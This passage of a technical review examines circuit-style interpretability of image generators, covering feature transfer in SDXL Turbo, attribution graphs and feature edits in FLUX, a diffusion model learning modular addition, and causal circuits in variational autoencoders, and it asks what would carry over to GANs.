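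A cruder method, which transferred a block's whole update from one picture to the other without dividing it into features, was also highly effective. As the researchers moved more features at normal strength, the results approached those of this cruder method. A successful transfer therefore shows that the block's update carries the relevant information, but it is weak evidence that the network uses these particular features. A stricter test would compare them with features from a random dictionary, as recent work on language models has done.

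Many of SDXL Turbo's features probably existed before its adversarial training, so they also reveal less about that training than the model's history might suggest. The autoencoders trained on its one-step pictures also worked on the original SDXL, the diffusion model that engineers distilled into Turbo. This fits Zheng and Yang's view that an adversarial phase mostly unlocks what a model has already learned from diffusion training.

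### Tracing a feature back to its causes

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted a method from research on language models to find connections between features in FLUX.1 schnell, a text-to-image model that takes four denoising steps. The model's first 19 blocks keep separate streams of values for the text and the image. The streams exchange information only through attention, an operation in which each position takes a weighted sum of values from other positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, then processes each position separately.

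The MLPs make it hard to trace connections between features. Whether one feature raises another depends on many nonlinear units between them, and a sparse autoencoder only describes the values at one point. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it replaces the MLP by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input.

Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. They also adjusted each transcoder's input for the denoising step, because the network's values change a lot between steps.

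The remaining nonlinear operations still stand in the way of a simple sum. For one prompt and one step, the researchers therefore fix the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had in that run. They also add a stored correction for each transcoder's error. As long as the same features stay active, the target feature's value before the ReLU, h\*, is then an exact sum:

$$h^* - b^* = \sum_{\text{sources}} A_{\text{source}}$$

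The constant b\* contains everything that doesn't depend on a source. An earlier feature's contribution A is its strength multiplied by the total weight of the paths from it to the target.

FLUX often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In an illustration with invented numbers, the text features for "stop sign" have a strength of 2 and a weight of 3 towards a "red" image feature, so they contribute +6. The features for "white" have a strength of 4 and a weight of −1, so they contribute −4. The total is +2, and the sign comes out red. Mazur and colleagues found this pattern of opposing contributions in FLUX itself.

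Repeating the calculation for the sources, and then for their sources, produces an attribution graph. Each graph took about 40 minutes to compute on one high-end graphics processor. For a feature in the image stream, the median graph had 10,356 points. Merging copies of the same feature at different positions reduced this to 900, and removing points with little influence reduced it to 310, joined by about 16,000 connections.

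### How well do the graphs describe the network?

The sum directly measures completeness for each target feature. The table shows the average shares for 35 targets in the text stream and 51 in the image stream.

| Source of the target's value | Text targets | Image targets |
|---|---|---|
| Named features | 84.1% | 46.1% |
| Transcoder errors and features left untraced | 3.5% | 30.1% |
| The network's inputs | 5.9% | 11.9% |
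| Small contributions left out of the graph | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The graphs explain text features much better than image features, for which named sources account for less than half of the value. Even a graph with a perfect score would explain only one feature at one position and one denoising step. The graphs also don't cover the 41 blocks between the traced blocks and the finished picture. Because the researchers fixed the attention weights, the graphs show where information came from but not why attention selected it.

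Mazur and colleagues tested whether the graphs are faithful by removing features from the original network. For each of the 86 graphs, they removed the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured how much the other features changed. They then compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking the graph predicted. The average correlation was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

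This is good evidence that the graphs capture real influences, but the test compares only the sizes of the effects. A graph could get a perfect score even if it didn't distinguish features that suppress a target from features that support it. Connections with similar predicted effects could also differ tenfold in their actual effects. And the test checks connections one by one, so it doesn't show that the features in a graph could produce the behaviour without the rest of the network.

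Removing weak features makes the graphs smaller, but doesn't show that all 310 remaining points are necessary. On a sample of 30 targets, tripling the number of calculations roughly doubled the size of the graphs, from 317 to 652 points, but raised the correlation only from 0.66 to 0.69. This suggests that many of the added points contribute little.

### Do the graphs lead to better edits?

If a graph shows real causes, it should help researchers choose what to change. Mazur and colleagues tested this on eight prompts asking for unusual colours, with 30 pictures per prompt. In one condition, they suppressed only the "red" image feature. In four others, they also suppressed three text features, chosen in different ways. One annotator judged the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them.

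| How the researchers chose the extra features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with "red" | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

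Editing the features selected using the graph worked much better than steering a single feature. Its advantage over editing features that are often active together with "red" is less clear. The 5.4 percentage point difference in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant, so the main benefit was that the graph's edit destroyed fewer objects. Nearly all of its roughly 33 failures were pictures of a blue strawberry, where it destroyed the object in all 30. With only eight prompts, a few difficult objects could change the comparison considerably.

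The graph had a clearer advantage in tests on two other models. Among pictures that had the wrong colour before editing, the graph's edit corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1 dev and 65.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Editing features that are often active together with "red" corrected 62.7% and 41.4%, and destroyed more objects in both models. Only a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, assessed the results.

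The graphs also revealed a feature that suppresses cats when the prompt asks for a dog. Strongly suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. Reversing the cat-suppressing feature alone produced no cats. When the researchers combined the two edits, a cat replaced the dog in 36.1% of pictures, even though they suppressed the dog features less strongly. This suggests that some objects are absent because the network suppresses them. The combined edit also used different strengths, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

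All these edits are extreme. In the colour experiment, the researchers multiplied each feature's strength by −80, so a strength of 2 became −160. The transcoder's features are never negative in normal use, so the edit does far more than remove them. It may change the picture in ways that have little to do with the features' usual role.

One control makes this less worrying. In an experiment on reflections, the researchers multiplied a feature the graph ranked highly by −30, and the reflections often disappeared or weakened. When they did the same to two low-ranked features, none of the 85 pictures changed. A large multiplier is therefore not enough to produce an effect, and the graph's ranking predicted which features would matter.

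### A task with a known solution

Nobody knows the correct algorithm for drawing a church, so there is nothing to check a proposed circuit against. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, chose a task with a known algorithm. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and the network receives pictures of two letters and draws the letter for their sum. After 22, counting starts again at 0. For example, U (20) plus I (8) makes 28, which becomes 5, so the network should draw an F.

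Earlier research on language-model-style networks had found a solution that treats each number as an angle. It turns the numbers a and b into angles α and β, and combines them by the rule

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{2\pi k a}{23}, \quad \beta = \frac{2\pi k b}{23}$$

together with the matching identity for the sine. Angles suit the task because adding 23 to a number turns the angle by a whole number of full circles and leaves it where it was. The number k sets how many circles that is.

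Kim and colleagues trained a single-layer diffusion transformer on 90% of the possible pairs. It first memorised them, and only much later learned to add the pairs it had not seen. Inside the attention step, the network's values followed the waves for k = 1, 3, 7 and 9. Just before the next nonlinear step, its values contained the products of waves that the identity requires.

The details match closely. For k = 1, the two products in the cosine identity should have equal weights with opposite signs, and the measured weights were 138,910 and −139,849. For the four selected values of k, the identities explained between 87% and 96% of the variance in the quantities the researchers read out. They had to show the network the correct answer to find the directions for this readout, but that did not guarantee a match, since the same procedure explained 1% or less of the variance for every other k.

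The match shows that the network's values have the right form, but not that the network uses them to add. To test this, one could remove the four waves and see whether the network stops adding correctly, then remove other waves of equal size as a control. Kim and colleagues don't report such a test. They intervened on the input instead. In a version with 256 handwritten examples of each letter, they replaced the noise with a wrong answer partway through the 50 denoising steps. The network corrected some of the wrong answers inserted early on, but none inserted from step 20 onwards.

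The wave pattern also became less distinct during denoising, and the moment when it broke down fastest closely predicted when correction would fail. This held across several sets of numbers and two kinds of handwriting, but not in two variants of a simpler task, in which the network learned to predict the noise or a mixture of noise and image. In those variants, the measured breakdown was fastest at steps 3 and 1, while correction failed at steps 34 and 36. The link between the wave pattern and error correction therefore depends on the training method, at least as Kim and colleagues measure it.

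### Circuits that leave out the drawing

Some researchers use the word "circuit" for a much less detailed account. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studies variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses the data and a decoder rebuilds it. Its circuits consist of latent numbers and the encoder pathways that lead to them. The paper measures a latent number's causal strength by varying that number and recording how much the decoder's output changes.

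Earlier work varied every latent number from −3 to 3, which can exaggerate the influence of numbers that normally vary little. If a number's standard deviation is only 0.1, this range extends 30 standard deviations from its average and, with a roughly linear decoder, exaggerates its influence about tenfold. Roy and colleagues scaled the range to each number's usual variation, a precaution that would also suit the extreme edits in FLUX.

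These circuits treat the decoder as a single step. They can show which latent numbers matter, but they can't faithfully or completely explain how the decoder turns those numbers into a picture. A GAN's generator corresponds to the decoder, so these circuits leave the part most relevant to GANs unexplained.

The study compared five kinds of variational autoencoder on one image dataset and four datasets of tables. The circuits for tables were about half as modular as those for images. In one kind of autoencoder, the average causal strength was 0.133 for images and 0.043 for tables. If circuits differ this much between types of data, they may also differ between types of generator, so results from one setting may not apply to another.

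### What would carry over to a GAN?

None of these accounts meets all four requirements. The table compares them with the tree units of the church generator.

| Account | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Predicts new interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree units in a Progressive GAN | Not tested | No, 46.7% of tree area remained | Not tested | Yes, for removing trees from new pictures |
| Features in four blocks of SDXL Turbo | Not tested | No, connections missing | Not tested | Partly |
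| Graphs for single features in FLUX | Partly | 84% for text features, 46% for image features | Not shown | Partly, with extreme edits |
| Addition in a one-layer diffusion model | Right form, but no causal test | Not tested for the whole network | Not tested | Not tested on the waves themselves |

None of the GAN studies described so far traces a circuit from the latent vector to an object through named components. The only GAN work that Roy and colleagues cite in their review of related work is the dissection of single units. Someone may have traced such a circuit, but the best-known results identify only units, channels and directions.

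In one respect, a GAN would be easier to trace than a diffusion model, because it makes a picture in a single pass. In FLUX, a diffusion model, the connections change from step to step. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the influence on 20 image features in the first step and 5.4% in the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them in the last two removed it from none. A graph of one step therefore describes only part of the process.

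The order in which a diffusion model builds an image over its denoising steps may partly carry over to a network's layers. Surkov and colleagues note that earlier work found layout forming before material and style over those steps, and that SDXL Turbo's blocks seem to follow a similar order within one pass. StyleGAN's layers also control layout first, then objects, then the final rendering. But these similarities in broad roles don't show that the networks use the same circuits.

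A GAN is harder to explain because it has no text prompt. Researchers can name a text feature by checking which words activate it, and much of the explanation in the FLUX graphs begins with such features. When a prompt put a red house on the left or right, the graph for the "red" feature included text features for that side. Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable location features in the image stream.

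A church generator has nothing that corresponds to the word "left". Its graphs would end at 512 latent numbers, which need not mean anything individually. The graphs explain 46% for image features and 84% for text features. The 46% is therefore the better guide to what we could expect from a GAN, although even those image features draw on the prompt.

Contributions are easier to trace through convolution than through attention, because a convolution's weights are the same for every picture, while attention weights depend on the prompt and the picture. For one picture from a Progressive GAN, a researcher could record which values were negative and how much the network rescaled each position, then keep both fixed. Every unit's value would then be an exact sum of contributions from earlier units, so the researcher wouldn't need transcoders, which introduce errors. But single units may not be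 the right parts for an explanation, and using learned features instead would bring back errors.

This kind of tracing could help explain why doors don't appear in the sky. A researcher could activate the same door units on a wall and in the sky, choose a later unit that is active where doors appear, and list the contributions to it in both cases. Large negative contributions from sky units would suggest cancellation, much as FLUX's dog prompts suppress cats, while missing contributions from building units would suggest a lack of support. The calculation also works when the later unit is inactive, because it explains the unit's value before the nonlinear step.
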